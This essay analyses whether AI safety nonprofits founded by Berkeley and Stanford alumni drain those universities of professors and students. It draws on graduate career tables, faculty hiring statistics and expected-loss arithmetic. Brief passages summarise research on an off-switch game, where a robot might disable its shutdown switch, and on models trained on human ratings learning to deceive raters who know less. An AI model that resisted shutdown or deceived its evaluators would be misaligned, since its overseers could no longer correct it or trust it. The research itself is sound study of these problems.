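# Whether AI safety spinouts drain Berkeley and Stanford of faculty and students

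## The claim, and what would show it to be true

AI safety is research that tries to keep artificial intelligence systems from doing serious harm, whether through accident, misuse or a loss of human control. Many of its researchers studied or taught at the University of California, Berkeley, or Stanford University, and since about 2021 some of them have set up organizations, mostly nonprofits, to do safety research off campus. A safety spinout is a nonprofit or company working on AI safety whose founders studied or taught at Berkeley or Stanford. Some spinouts are very small. The Center for AI Safety, one of the best known, had little more than a dozen employees in 2023, according to the TIME article *Dan Hendrycks*. Frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, recruit from the same departments with far more money.

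Some people argue that AI safety spinouts drain Berkeley and Stanford of faculty and students. Their strongest argument starts from the fact that few people can supervise doctoral work on AI safety. Spinouts appeal to these people, and to graduates about to become supervisors, because they offer full-time safety research with no teaching and less commercial pressure than a frontier lab. On this view, each recruit would otherwise have supervised a dozen or more students over a career, and some of those students would have become supervisors too. A handful of recruits today would then mean many fewer trained researchers in fifteen years, and a nonprofit with a fixed agenda and a young staff could not make up the difference.

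Safety research has moved towards companies and nonprofits "that are better resourced, and can move faster, than universities", as Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* put it. But the same article quotes Naomi Saphra, a Harvard researcher who studies the inner workings of AI models, as saying that safety is now a hot topic in computer science departments and that "Academia is not hurting for students." If the field grows fast enough, universities' share of the work can shrink even as more people want to do it there. An online essay, *We Should Prepare for a Larger Representation of Academia in AI Safety*, had forecast that academia would add safety researchers faster than companies like OpenAI and DeepMind. If students are plentiful, supervisors could still run short, so the argument about spinouts has to be about supervisors.

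*There should be more AI safety orgs* also makes a case for the opposite policy. It accepts that a newcomer would normally do better to join an existing organization and get mentorship there, but argues that the field is currently far enough from normal to justify founding new ones.

Figures for AI research as a whole do little to settle the question, because they don't separate spinouts from the rest of industry. *Towards Industrial Convergence* (2025) repeats an earlier estimate that 70% of new PhDs go directly into industry. *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) treats the migration of AI researchers out of universities as well documented, and reports that industry produced 90% of notable AI models in 2024. These figures make it likely that Berkeley and Stanford would be losing people even if no spinouts existed.

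### From a doctorate to a faculty post

A doctorate in computer science takes about five or six years. The student joins a professor's research group, publishes papers and writes a dissertation. Transformer puts the student's stipend at roughly a fifth of the median salary of OpenAI's technical staff. Many graduates who want an academic career work for a few years as postdocs, researchers on short contracts in another professor's group, and then apply for a tenure-track post, a university job that can become permanent and carries the right to supervise doctoral students. The new assistant professor builds a group, and some years later the university reviews the record and grants tenure or ends the appointment.

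The Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), which the computer scientist Stuart Russell founded at Berkeley in 2016, has had people at each of these stages. Serina Chang earned her doctorate at Stanford, was a postdoc at Microsoft Research in New York, and is an assistant professor at Berkeley, according to CHAI's *Our People*. Karthika Mohan earned hers at the University of California, Los Angeles, was a postdoc under Russell from 2017 to 2021, and then moved to a post at Oregon State University. Neither became a professor where she had studied. Two cases cannot establish that this is the usual pattern, but if it is, a Berkeley graduate who gives up an academic career for a spinout is mostly a loss to some other university.

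Professors teach courses, raise the grants that pay for students and write the letters that help them find jobs. For a doctoral student, supervision probably matters most. Gleave, Ortega and McGowan (2024) explain why in *More people getting into AI safety should do a PhD*. The post mainly gives the views of Adam Gleave, who took his doctorate at Berkeley and runs a spinout, FAR.AI. He is therefore recommending a route that competes with his own organization for people. Testing a research idea can take six months, but an experienced supervisor can often tell at once whether it is promising, so a student who proposes ideas every week gets feedback weekly instead of twice a year. Over about five years, this can train the student to be what Gleave calls a research lead, someone who generates ideas, discards the weak ones and decides what to do when results come in. He doubts that the nonprofits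 do this equally well, since many have set their agendas in advance and employ junior researchers who may not be able to mentor.

One commenter on the post objected that many doctoral programmes teach bad methods and reward obscure writing. Gleave accepted much of the criticism but answered that even a mediocre programme teaches habits such as running an experiment several times and reporting confidence intervals, which he often found missing among safety researchers without a doctorate or close mentoring. This is one practitioner's impression, though an informed one, and he added that universities select their students, which may explain part of what he saw.

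One professor's advising load is easier to estimate. Stanford Trustworthy AI Research, led by assistant professor Sanmi Koyejo, lists 16 doctoral students and six postdocs, as well as master's students and undergraduates. Gleave thinks most people need at least an hour of mentoring every other week. At that rate, 16 doctoral students need at least eight hours a week, on top of the professor's teaching and reading of drafts. Postdocs and older students do some of the mentoring, but they need advising too.

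### Departure, net loss and training loss

People may use "drain" to mean several things, and evidence for one is often weak evidence for the others.

A departure is a person leaving the university, whether or not anyone replaces them. Dated biographies and staff pages can usually establish one, but professors with two jobs are harder to count. Jacob Steinhardt is chief executive of the nonprofit Transluce and also runs a research group at Berkeley, according to LawZero's *Jacob Steinhardt*, so founding Transluce was not in itself a departure. A move to a new employer may also be temporary. In June 2026 Meta hired three founders of the security company Virtue AI, including Koyejo, according to Axios' *Meta poaches Virtue AI bigwigs to boost security* (2026). By 2 October Meta was letting go of the employees it had hired from Virtue AI, according to Gold's *Meta parts ways with Virtue AI*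 (2026). Classifying such a case requires knowing whether the professor resigned or took a leave of absence, a fixed period away from a post to which the professor may return.

Net loss is departures minus replacements, new hires and returns. Showing it takes more evidence, including a full list of a department's faculty over several years, with each person's subject. The staff page at CHAI provides a small example. Tom Griffiths, who once directed a laboratory at Berkeley, is now at Princeton, and according to the page his fellow psychologist Tania Lombrozo moved there in July 2018. The page also lists two newer assistant professors at Berkeley, Chang and Emma Pierson. Counting only exits would give two losses, while comparing total headcount would give none. Neither answer is quite right, because a computer scientist does not replace a psychologist. No spinout was involved in either move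 to Princeton, and departments often lose and gain faculty for ordinary reasons.

Training loss means courses not taught and students not supervised because someone left or is on leave. The evidence is in course catalogues, the number of doctoral students each professor advises before and after, and whether the professor still admits new ones. Training loss can occur without any departure, when a founder keeps the university title but has less time for students. A departure may also cause no training loss if colleagues take over the supervision. Even when a department replaces a professor and has no net loss of faculty, its students can get less supervision for several years because a new assistant professor starts without a group.

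The strong claim is ultimately about training, so teaching outside the universities also matters. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* projects that research fellowships in the field will graduate 2,000 to 2,500 people in 2026, many from programmes that accept fewer than 3% of applicants. If those fellowships teach what a supervisor teaches, the loss to the field is smaller than the loss to the campus. Gleave's description of how research judgement develops gives some reason to doubt that they teach all of it.

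### The counterfactual

A person's counterfactual is what they would have done if the spinout had not existed. Without knowing it, we can't infer cause from any of the counts above.

Suppose ten students finish doctorates on AI safety at one university in the same year, and two of them join a nonprofit. All ten leave, as graduates normally do, so the university loses two future professors only if those two would have won faculty posts. If each had a one in five chance of winning and accepting a post, the expected loss is 2 × 0.2 = 0.4 of a professor. If in three cases out of four the department would have found another candidate just as good, the expected loss falls to 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.1. More generally, each recruit adds *p* × (1 − *r*) to the expected loss, where *p* is the chance that the person would have become a professor and *r* is the chance that someone equally good fills the place.

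The 70% estimate puts a rough ceiling on *p* for an average graduate. If seven in ten go straight into industry, at most three in ten were headed for a faculty post, and most of those still had to win one. But people who choose a safety nonprofit over a frontier lab may well lean towards academic work more than most, which would raise *p*. Where graduates actually went is a better guide than the ceiling.

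For a sitting professor, who already has the post, *p* is the probability that they would have stayed and kept teaching as before without the spinout. If they would otherwise have taken a job at a frontier lab, the spinout may have kept them on campus at least part-time.

Individual careers rarely show clearly whether a spinout drew someone out of academia. Andrew Critch took a doctorate in mathematics at Berkeley and, according to his CHAI biography, has had offers of university faculty and research positions in several subjects. He is now chief executive of Encultured AI and a part-time research scientist at CHAI. He could have had an academic career, so he looks like a loss to the universities. But he has also worked as an algorithmic trader and as a fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an older safety nonprofit, and the biography does not date the offers. To attribute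 the loss to Encultured, we would need to know which offers he had turned down before the company existed.

Hiring someone who was never going to be a professor does not drain a university's faculty, and by the same test, a gift does not strengthen the university if it changes nobody's work. A contributor to *The role of academia in AI safety* suspected that a university given money for a professorship in the field would spend it on what its professors already planned to do and describe that work as safety research in the press release.

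### The spinouts and their founders

Five organizations clearly fit the definition. The definition excludes many of their neighbours, including the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, neither studied nor taught at either university. It also excludes CHAI, because CHAI is part of Berkeley.

| Organization | Founded | Founders | Tie to Berkeley or Stanford | Status on founding |
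|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment Research Center | 2021 | Paul Christiano | Berkeley doctorate | Graduate, previously at OpenAI |
| FAR.AI | By July 2022 | Adam Gleave, Karl Berzins | Gleave: Berkeley doctorate | Gleave: doctoral student |
| Center for AI Safety | By May 2023 | Dan Hendrycks, Oliver Zhang | Hendrycks: Berkeley doctorate | Hendrycks: graduate |
| Transluce | 2024 | Jacob Steinhardt, Sarah Schwettmann | Steinhardt: Stanford doctorate, Berkeley professor | Steinhardt: serving professor |
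| Virtue AI | 2024 | Bo Li, Dawn Song, Carlos Guestrin, Sanmi Koyejo | Song: Berkeley doctorate and professor; Guestrin and Koyejo: Stanford professors | Song, Guestrin and Koyejo: serving professors |

The Alignment Research Center does theoretical work on making AI systems act as people intend. Its founder, Paul Christiano, previously ran the language model alignment team at OpenAI, so he came from a frontier lab, not a campus. METR, a nonprofit that tests what frontier models can do, began as an Alignment Research Center project named ARC Evals, according to METR's *Paul Christiano*.

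FAR.AI started as the Fund for Alignment Research. Its launch announcement named four leaders, Gleave and Scott Emmons, both then doctoral candidates at Berkeley, Ethan Perez of New York University, and Claudia Shi of Columbia. Its current page, *FAR.AI is an AI security research and adoption non-profit*, names Gleave and Berzins as co-founders. Gleave did not drop out to run it; CHAI dates his doctoral study from 2017 to 2023. The fund also set out to supply engineers to academic researchers and was trying out a collaboration with Steinhardt's laboratory at Berkeley. Hendrycks founded the Center for AI Safety after finishing his doctorate, according to TIME. For these three organizations, the only question is whether a student or graduate would otherwise have become a professor.

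Transluce and Virtue AI are different because their founders already had students. Steinhardt was leading a group at Berkeley. Lightspeed's *Virtue AI* dates that company to 2024. Li became its chief executive, Guestrin its chief scientist and Koyejo its chief responsible AI officer, while Song joined the board. When Song went to Meta two years later, Wallstreetcn's *计算机安全第一人宋晓冬，加入Meta* still described her as a Berkeley professor.

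## Where safety-focused doctoral graduates went

Berkeley's graduates are easier to count than Stanford's, because CHAI trains doctoral students in AI safety and publishes their later jobs. The Berkeley count of 16 includes everyone the center lists as a former doctoral student, plus Scott Emmons, who earned his doctorate under Russell and is now listed as an affiliate. Thirteen of the 16 are listed with start and finish years, and they finished between 2017 and 2024. The count excludes former postdocs, interns and staff, and any students from Steinhardt's Berkeley group who are not on the center's list.

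Each person's job falls into one of six categories: faculty, postdoc, safety nonprofit, frontier lab, government or other. The first job is the earliest one held after the doctorate, according to the person's biography. If the biography mentions only one such job, it counts as both first and present.

| Graduate | Doctoral study | First job | Present job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dorsa Sadigh | 2012–2017 | Stanford, assistant professor | The same |
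| Jaime Fernandez Fisac | 2013–2018 | Waymo | Princeton, assistant professor |
| Dylan Hadfield-Menell | 2013–2020 | MIT, assistant professor | The same |
| Rohin Shah | 2014–2020 | Google DeepMind | The same |
| Thanard Kurutach | 2016–2020 | Cruise | The same |
| Thomas Krendl Gilbert | 2015–2021 | Cornell Tech, postdoc | Hortus AI, chief executive |
| Vael Gates | 2016–2021 | Stanford, postdoc | FAR.AI, head of community |
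| Smitha Milli | 2017–2022 | Postdoc | Meta |
| Dan Hendrycks | 2018–2022 | Center for AI Safety | The same |
| Adam Gleave | 2017–2023 | FAR.AI | The same |
| Michael Dennis | 2016–2023 | Google DeepMind | The same |
| Sam Toyer | 2018–2024 | OpenAI | The same |
| Olivia Watkins | 2019–2024 | OpenAI | The same |
| Scott Emmons | Not given | Google DeepMind | The same |
| Daniel Filan | Not given | MATS | The same |
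| Lawrence Chan | 2023 | Redwood Research | METR |

Six of the 16 graduates (38%) now work at frontier labs and five (31%) at safety nonprofits. Three (19%) are professors, two (13%) are at other companies, and none works for a government. Slightly more of them started in academia. Five first went to frontier labs, four to nonprofits, three to postdocs, two to faculty posts and two to self-driving car companies. All three who began as postdocs have since left universities, Gates for FAR.AI, Milli for Meta and Gilbert for his own company. Fisac moved from Waymo to Princeton.

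With so few people, a few doubtful cases can change the ranking. Filan and Chan both work at nonprofits, but their biographies still describe them as doctoral students, so they may have left without finishing. Without them, frontier labs have 6 of 14 (43%) and nonprofits 3 of 14 (21%). Milli studies AI and society at Meta, which some people would not call frontier lab work, and Hortus AI might count as a safety organization under a loose definition. Reclassifying both, while still counting Filan and Chan, would put the safety organizations ahead by six to five.

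CHAI's list is also out of date. It still includes Hanlin Zhu and Niklas Lauffer, both students of Russell, as current students, but according to BAIR (2026), the Berkeley Artificial Intelligence Research Lab, Zhu is going to OpenAI and Lauffer to Google DeepMind. Adding them gives the labs 8 of 18 (44%) and the nonprofits 5 of 18 (28%). Another seven people listed as current students began in 2019 or 2020, so some have probably left. The labs would lead by 15 to 5 if all seven went to labs, and the nonprofits would lead by 12 to 8 if all seven went to nonprofits. The labs are ahead on most readings, though not by a large margin at this one center.

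Of the seven people who finished by 2021, three became professors, and all three had finished by 2020, before the earliest of the five spinouts existed. None of the six who finished from 2022 to 2024 is a professor. Four went to frontier labs, and the other two, Gleave and Hendrycks, founded spinouts. This timing fits the claim that spinouts drain universities, but twice as many of the six went to labs as to spinouts, and the ratio is three to one when Zhu and Lauffer, who also went to labs, are included. Some of the recent graduates may also return to academia, as Fisac did after Waymo.

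The careers of the same 16 people give a rough estimate of how many professors universities have lost to the nonprofits. Five went to nonprofits, and three of the other eleven became professors. If the five had become professors at the same rate, they would have added 5 × 3/11, or about 1.4, professors. The loss is smaller if equally good candidates would fill the same posts. It is at most five, which assumes that all five would otherwise have won faculty posts and that nobody equally good was available.

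The spinouts recruited only two of these people. Gates joined FAR.AI, and Chan joined METR, an offshoot of the Alignment Research Center. Gleave and Hendrycks founded the organizations they run. Filan is a research manager at MATS, a fellowship that gives new safety researchers mentors and funding and is not one of the five spinouts.

### Individual careers

Hadfield-Menell, Fisac and Gates all once worked on how a robot can learn what a person wants. In 2016 Hadfield-Menell and his advisers described cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, a formal game in which the robot must learn this while cooperating with the person. The next year they added the off-switch game, in which a person wants to turn off a robot that can disable its switch. They found that a robot is more likely to let the person turn it off if it is uncertain about the value of the possible outcomes. Earlier solutions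 to the cooperative game had assumed that both players were perfectly rational and could coordinate in advance. Fisac, with Gates and Hadfield-Menell, assumed instead that the person acts partly to teach, and that the robot knows its teacher is imperfect. The resulting robots collaborated better.

Hadfield-Menell finished his doctorate in 2020 and was due to start as an assistant professor in July 2021 at MIT, where he had done his master's degree. Fisac worked as a research scientist at Waymo before joining Princeton, where he planned to study how AI systems can use models of human thinking to interact safely with people. Gates finished in 2021, went to Stanford as a postdoc with plans to write an ethnography of AI researchers, and is now head of community at FAR.AI.

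Of everyone in the count, Gates, a researcher on an academic path at Stanford who then joined the spinout FAR.AI, comes closest to fitting the drain argument. But the case is weak, because the postdoc would have ended anyway, Gates's biography mentions no faculty offer, and building a community of researchers is a different job from a professor's. On this evidence, Stanford lost a postdoc who had some chance of becoming a professor somewhere.

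Shah explained why he turned to safety, but not why he chose his employer. He began his doctorate in program synthesis, the automatic writing of computer programs, and joined CHAI in his fourth year after becoming convinced that building safe AI mattered. He finished in 2020 and works on Google DeepMind's safety team for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities. Toyer works on OpenAI's model safety team. Both men continued doing safety research at a frontier lab, so choosing a lab over a spinout did not mean leaving the field. The two moves look the same from the university's side, since neither man now supervises doctoral students as a professor.

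Emmons helped to lead FAR.AI when it launched as the Fund for Alignment Research, and is now a research scientist at Google DeepMind. His research has included showing how an AI system trained on human ratings can learn to deceive when it has information its raters lack. If he had stayed at FAR.AI, the table would list him as a third founder and the count would be six to five in the nonprofits' favour. His move suggests that the spinouts have to compete with the labs even for their own founders.

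Gleave and Hendrycks are harder to judge, because founders are unusual people and nobody can know what they would otherwise have done. The best available comparison is with the four others who finished between 2022 and 2024, all of whom now work at frontier labs. This suggests that Gleave and Hendrycks would most likely have taken jobs at OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Meta if they had not founded spinouts. Gleave's enthusiasm for doctoral training is slight evidence that he might have chosen academia, but he recommended the doctorate as preparation for research, and his argument also applies to people who plan to leave the university afterwards.

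When a student like Gleave leaves, a department can lose both a researcher and a mentor. Gleave developed a way to compare reward functions, the formulas that define a learning system's goal, and showed that an opponent whose moves look random can beat an AI player. He also mentored interns. One of them, Erik Jenner, worked with him on making reward functions easier to interpret, then came to Berkeley in 2022 as a doctoral student of Russell's. CHAI also relied on other doctoral students, including Shah and Dennis, to supervise interns. The center lost Gleave's mentoring when he graduated in 2023, and would have lost it whatever job he took.

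### Stanford's graduates

Stanford's public record is less specific. The obvious counterpart to Russell is Percy Liang, a computer scientist who supervised Steinhardt's doctorate. The *Percy Liang* entry in the Mathematics Genealogy Project, a database of who supervised whom, lists only two of his doctoral students, Steinhardt in 2018 and Daniel Selsam in 2019. Liang belongs to Stanford's natural language processing (NLP) group, which studies how computers handle human language. The group's *People* page lists 76 former doctoral students and gives jobs for 71 of them. The page is undated, omits graduation years and advisers, and does not include Selsam.

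Most of these 71 people never worked on safety, but their jobs indicate where graduates of a strong AI group go when the group has not selected them for an interest in safety. Twenty-six (37%) work at frontier labs, 17 (24%) are professors, and three (4%) are postdocs. The other 25 (35%) work for employers such as Apple, Amazon, Microsoft, start-ups and investment firms. None of the 71 works for a government agency, though one of the professors teaches at the United States Naval Academy.

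The 26 graduates at frontier labs include 14 listed at Google outside DeepMind. Excluding them leaves 12 of 71 (17%). Some of the 14 entries are old, and one still lists Google Brain, which Google merged into DeepMind in 2023. Counting a consulting professor and two people who combine a university affiliation with a company job would raise the number of professors from 17 to 20 (28%).

No entry clearly lists a job at a safety nonprofit. The closest is Atticus Geiger's, as a postdoc at the Practical AI Alignment and Interpretability Research Group. Counting that group as a safety nonprofit would give nonprofits 1 of 71 entries (1%), against at least 12 for the labs. Only two other entries describe a job in terms of safety or responsibility, Jesse Mu's on Anthropic's alignment team and Jenny Hong's in responsible AI at Meta. With Steinhardt, four people can reasonably represent Stanford's safety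 graduates, which is too few for percentages. Two are at frontier labs, one is a postdoc, and one is a Berkeley professor who also runs a spinout. Steinhardt had also worked at OpenAI as a research scientist, according to his speaker biography for the Singapore Conference on AI, so working at a frontier lab did not keep him out of academia.

The Stanford NLP Group names 39 former postdocs, of whom 22 (56%) are professors, more than twice the share among its doctoral graduates. Ten (26%) work at frontier labs, again counting all of Google, and none work at a safety nonprofit. Of CHAI's three former postdocs and research fellows, Karthika Mohan and Erdem Biyik are now professors and Alex Turner is at Google DeepMind. People take postdocs partly because they already want to be professors, so the postdoc itself may explain little of the difference. Still, at these rates, ten postdocs would include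 five or six future professors, compared with two or three among ten new graduates, so a spinout that hired mainly postdocs would harm universities more than the record so far suggests. Gates is the only postdoc in the Berkeley count.

### The class of 2026 and the national figures

The most recent data on Berkeley as a whole cover the 2026 graduates of BAIR, a laboratory that works on robotics, computer vision and language as well as safety. Of the 37 graduates, 23 announced a next step. Of those 23, four (17%) are going to frontier labs, one each to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI. Two (9%) have faculty posts, at the University of Chicago and the University of California, Los Angeles, and three (13%) have postdocs or fellowships. The remaining 14 (61%) are mostly joining or starting other companies. Two of those companies, Mistral AI and Thinking Machines Lab, also train large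 models, and counting them as frontier labs would raise the labs' share to 6 of 23 (26%).

None of the 23 named a safety nonprofit. Several of the graduates work on subjects close to safety. Lauffer has tested the risks that arise when several AI agents interact. Lisa Dunlap, who audits generative models, is going to Anthropic, and Grace Luo, who studies how to interpret and control them, is going to a company she doesn't name. Eve Fleisig, who evaluates how language models harm different groups of users, has a postdoc at Princeton. Sampada Deglurkar, who works on safety guarantees for robots and aircraft, was still looking for a job. A safety nonprofit might have wanted to hire any of the five. One year's announcements cannot establish a trend, and 14 graduates had no next step to report.

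| Destination | Berkeley safety graduates, first job | Berkeley safety graduates, present job | Stanford language group, listed job | Berkeley AI class of 2026, next step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faculty | 2 (13%) | 3 (19%) | 17 (24%) | 2 (9%) |
| Postdoc or fellowship | 3 (19%) | 0 | 3 (4%) | 3 (13%) |
| Safety nonprofit | 4 (25%) | 5 (31%) | 0 | 0 |
| Frontier lab | 5 (31%) | 6 (38%) | 26 (37%) | 4 (17%) |
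| Government | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Other | 2 (13%) | 2 (13%) | 25 (35%) | 14 (61%) |
| People | 16 | 16 | 71 | 23 |

About 41% of new AI doctoral graduates in North America went into industry in 2011 and 70.7% in 2022, according to the AI Index, Stanford's annual collection of AI statistics. The class of 2026 is in line with the later figure, with 18 of 23 (78%) going to companies of some kind. The Stanford language group is too, with 51 of 71 (72%), although its list mixes recent graduates with much older ones.

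CHAI's graduates went to industry less often than AI doctoral graduates nationally. Judged by first jobs, which is the fair comparison with the national figures, 7 of the 16 (44%) went to industry, whereas 11 would have done so at the 2022 national rate. The shortfall of four matches the four people who began at nonprofits. Five of the 16 (31%) took faculty posts or postdocs, while 29.3% of graduates nationally went anywhere other than industry in 2022, including government. CHAI's graduates therefore entered academia at least as often as AI graduates in general, and the nonprofits seem to have taken people whom companies would otherwise have hired.

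The CHAI figures are probably the best evidence against the drain in the destination data, but they have two weaknesses. Many of the 16 graduates finished before 2022, when the national share going to industry was presumably lower. At a share of 60%, nine or ten of them would have gone to companies, which is still more than the seven who did, though by a smaller margin. More seriously, students who choose a university safety center may already be more inclined toward academia than the average AI student, in which case they should be compared with a similarly inclined group. If half of them would normally have started in academia, the five who did would be three fewer than expected. Nobody has measured how inclined CHAI's students were toward academia when they arrived.

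### What graduates say they want

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University, asked 254 people with recent AI doctorates from leading American universities about their career preferences. The survey took place in 2020, a year before the earliest of the five spinouts, so the spinouts had not yet influenced the answers. When they finished their doctorates, 80% (about 203 people) had planned on a career in American academia and 60% (about 152) on one in the American private sector, so at least 40% must have had both in mind.

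These plans don't fit well with what graduates did. By 2022 seven in ten were going to industry, while four in five of the CSET respondents had planned on academia. Part of the gap exists because the figures cover different years, and some respondents probably meant a postdoc. Others must have wanted to stay in academia but found no suitable post or received a better offer. Stated intentions therefore don't give the value of *p*, the chance that a recruit would have become a professor. A graduate at a nonprofit who says she once wanted to be a professor is in the same position as most AI graduates, who did not become professors.

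Of the respondents, 75% (about 190) would consider working in academia, 68% (about 173) at a large company and 31% (about 79) in government. None of the 110 people in the three Berkeley and Stanford groups took a government job, so willingness to consider an employer is a poor predictor of whether someone will work there.

Between 64% and 70% of respondents (roughly 163 to 178 people) called each of four things extremely important in a job: room to grow, professional culture, technical challenge and ownership of their research. Professors have a lot of ownership because they choose what to study. A junior researcher at a safety nonprofit with a fixed agenda has less, but a founder has as much as a professor, which may help to explain why two of the CHAI graduates at nonprofits started their own. U.S. citizens mentioned a job's positive effect on society more often than international graduates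 did, and international graduates mentioned salary and immigration more often. If that still holds, safety nonprofits will find it easier to attract citizens than international graduates, who will be drawn more strongly to the higher pay at frontier labs. The survey questions didn't name either kind of employer.

The Stanford AI Lab's *sail graduates* page provides a more recent but much smaller sample of 11 people who were about to enter the job market. Ten wanted to be research scientists, a title that companies, nonprofits and universities all use. Four of the 11 listed faculty posts, and only Rishi Bommasani listed nothing else. Bommasani and Siddharth Karamcheti, the two who studied under Liang, both wanted faculty posts. So did all three people who listed responsible AI as an interest, but only one of the other eight. The sample is tiny, but it gives some support to the suspicion that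 graduates interested in the social side of AI are more drawn to academia than their classmates, which would raise *p*. Kyle Hsu, the only one whose research summary mentions safety, wanted to be a research scientist.

### Graduates who become professors elsewhere

Some versions of the drain argument count every graduate who leaves as a loss, which would include Hadfield-Menell at MIT and Fisac at Princeton. By that measure, universities lose nearly everyone they train. Of the 20 professors among the CHAI and Stanford language graduates, only Dora Demszky, at Stanford's School of Education, works at the university that awarded her doctorate. Sadigh moved from Berkeley to Stanford, and Steinhardt moved from Stanford to Berkeley. The other 17 are at universities elsewhere.

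These graduates were never on the faculty where they studied, so their leaving does not shrink it. Some also train students who go on to Berkeley. Julian Yocum took his bachelor's and master's degrees at MIT, where Hadfield-Menell advised him, and began a doctorate at Berkeley in 2024. Robin Jia, a graduate of the Stanford language group who is now a professor at the University of Southern California, says that Ryan Wang, a former undergraduate in his laboratory, is now a doctoral student at Berkeley. Biyik completed his doctorate at Stanford under Sadigh, then went to Berkeley as a postdoc under Russell and Anca Dragan, and then joined the faculty at the University of Southern California. Russell took his own doctorate at Stanford in 1986. These examples show that people circulate, but not how many, and a professor at MIT does not help a Berkeley student who needs an adviser this year. Still,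 a graduate who becomes a professor elsewhere adds to the number of people who can train safety researchers, and it would be a mistake to count that against the field.

Only 3 of the 20 professors (15%) ended up at Berkeley or Stanford, which limits the damage that a nonprofit can do to those two universities. If about 1.4 of the five CHAI graduates at nonprofits would otherwise have become professors, Berkeley and Stanford together could expect to have hired about 0.2 of them. Even if all five would have become professors, the two universities could expect to have hired fewer than one, and other universities the rest.

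## The faculty job market for safety researchers

One argument against the drain claim is that spinouts do not reduce the number of professors, because universities open a limited number of tenure-track posts and more people want them than can have them. When a candidate joins a nonprofit instead, the university hires the next candidate.

Suppose 100 qualified people apply for 5 posts and 3 of them leave for a spinout. The universities still hire 5 professors from the remaining 97. The chance *r* of an equally good replacement is then 1, so the expected loss is zero even if all three would have won posts. This holds as long as there are many applicants and the lower-ranked ones are about as good as the top ones.

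### Doctorates and openings

The Computing Research Association (CRA) surveys the American and Canadian departments that award doctorates in computing. Responding departments awarded 2,198 doctorates in 2024–25, of which 1,909 were in computer science, according to CRA's *Doctoral Programs*. The total for 2023–24 was 2,352, but 153 departments reported that year, compared with 109 in 2024–25. Among the 63 that reported every year from 2020 to 2025, computer science doctorates rose 16% in 2024–25 to a record 1,351.

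Openings were much scarcer. In 2025, 101 departments tried to hire 388 assistant professors and hired 303, according to CRA's *Faculty Growth & Attrition*, or about one for every seven new doctorates. Of the 218 new assistant professors whose origin CRA knows, 74 (34%) came from another school, and most of them presumably gave up a post there. If the same share applies to all 303, about 200 of the jobs went to people new to the profession, or one for every 11 new doctorates. Postdocs made up 38% of the hires with known origins and people straight from a doctorate only 17%, so many of the people competing for these jobs finished their degrees years earlier.

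Most graduates don't compete for faculty jobs, though. Of the 1,515 American graduates in 2025 whose jobs CRA knows, 488 (32%) stayed in academia. If the same share of the 578 whose jobs are unknown also stayed, that would add 186. By this estimate, between 488 and 674 people started academic careers in a year with about 200 places for newcomers, which is two or three people for each place rather than 11.

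AI has its own pool of candidates for faculty jobs. The latest breakdown by subject is in *Taulbee Survey 2024* (Siek and Batten, 2025), which covers people who graduated in 2023–24.

| Specialty | Doctorates | Job known | Tenure-track post | Share of known jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI and machine learning | 545 | 497 | 44 | 9% |
| Human-computer interaction | 119 | 103 | 20 | 19% |
| Security | 114 | 98 | 24 | 24% |
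| All computing | 2,352 | 1,711 | 224 | 13% |

The count of 545 AI doctorates is a minimum, because departments did not report a specialty for another 545 graduates (coincidentally the same number). The tenure-track column includes only jobs in departments that award doctorates. Another 68 AI graduates became postdocs in those departments, and 229 went into industrial research.

These figures suggest that a recruit's chance of becoming a professor (*p*) is about one in six, below the ceiling of three in ten. In the Stanford language group, 56% of former postdocs are now professors. If the 68 AI postdocs did as well, 38 of them would join the 44 who already have faculty posts, for a total of 82 out of 497. This estimate is probably too high, since postdocs from a leading group should do better than most. But departments recruit heavily from a few universities, so a Berkeley or Stanford graduate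 has better odds than average. Among the graduates of Berkeley's safety center who did not go to nonprofits, three of 11 became professors.

Job advertisements give another measure of demand. Wills (2024), in *Analysis of Current and Future Computer Science Needs via Advertised Faculty Searches*, counted 865 tenure-track posts in computer science at 423 institutions for the 2024 hiring season, far more than CRA's 388, probably because many of the institutions award no doctorates. For 2026, Academic Jobs' *AI and Tech Roles Dominating Faculty Searches in Higher Education* gives 588 posts at 311 institutions, 29% of them in AI, data mining or machine learning. The article appears on a job board, does not name the report behind its numbers, and claims that the number of doctorates awarded is flat, which CRA's record contradicts. Its figures therefore need some caution, although the fall from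 865 to 588 is close to the 33% drop it reports.

If the 29% figure is right, departments advertised about 170 AI posts for 2026. Of the AI graduates of 2023–24, 160 took academic jobs of any kind, including postdocs and teaching posts. That is roughly one AI post for each new AI graduate who stays in academia, or far fewer candidates per post than 100 people for 5 posts. The actual number of candidates per post is higher, because earlier postdocs, candidates from abroad and professors who want to move also apply. But it is low enough that nobody can assume the next candidate is as good as the last.

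### Searches that fail

The argument that someone else will fill the seat fails when a post stays empty. Departments did not fill the post in 85 of the 388 assistant professor searches in 2025 (22%). CRA also collected 98 responses, covering all kinds of post, on why searches had failed. In 45 the department's offers were turned down, in 21 it had found no one who met its hiring goals, and in 15 the search was still going on. Refusals were a bigger problem than a lack of suitable candidates, and a department that had several refusals might well have hired someone who instead went to a spinout.

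Suppose a department has three candidates it would be glad to hire, and each would independently refuse an offer with probability 0.6. The search fails if all three refuse, which has probability 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.216, about the actual failure rate. With one candidate gone, the probability rises to 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. The department loses 0.144 of a professor on average, whereas under the seat-filling argument the loss would be zero.

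Other assumptions fit the same failure rate. If the department had ten acceptable candidates who each refused with probability 0.86, losing one would reduce expected hires by only 0.036. With two candidates who each refused with probability 0.47, losing one would reduce them by 0.25. The estimate therefore depends heavily on the length of the shortlist, which CRA does not publish. A strong candidate may be on several shortlists but can accept only one job, so universities together never lose more than one professor for each recruit.

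A department that fails to fill a post can often advertise it again the next year, so it goes only a year without a supervisor. Some of the people who turned down offers must have taken posts at other universities, which doesn't reduce the total number of professors. CRA's figures don't show how many went to companies or nonprofits.

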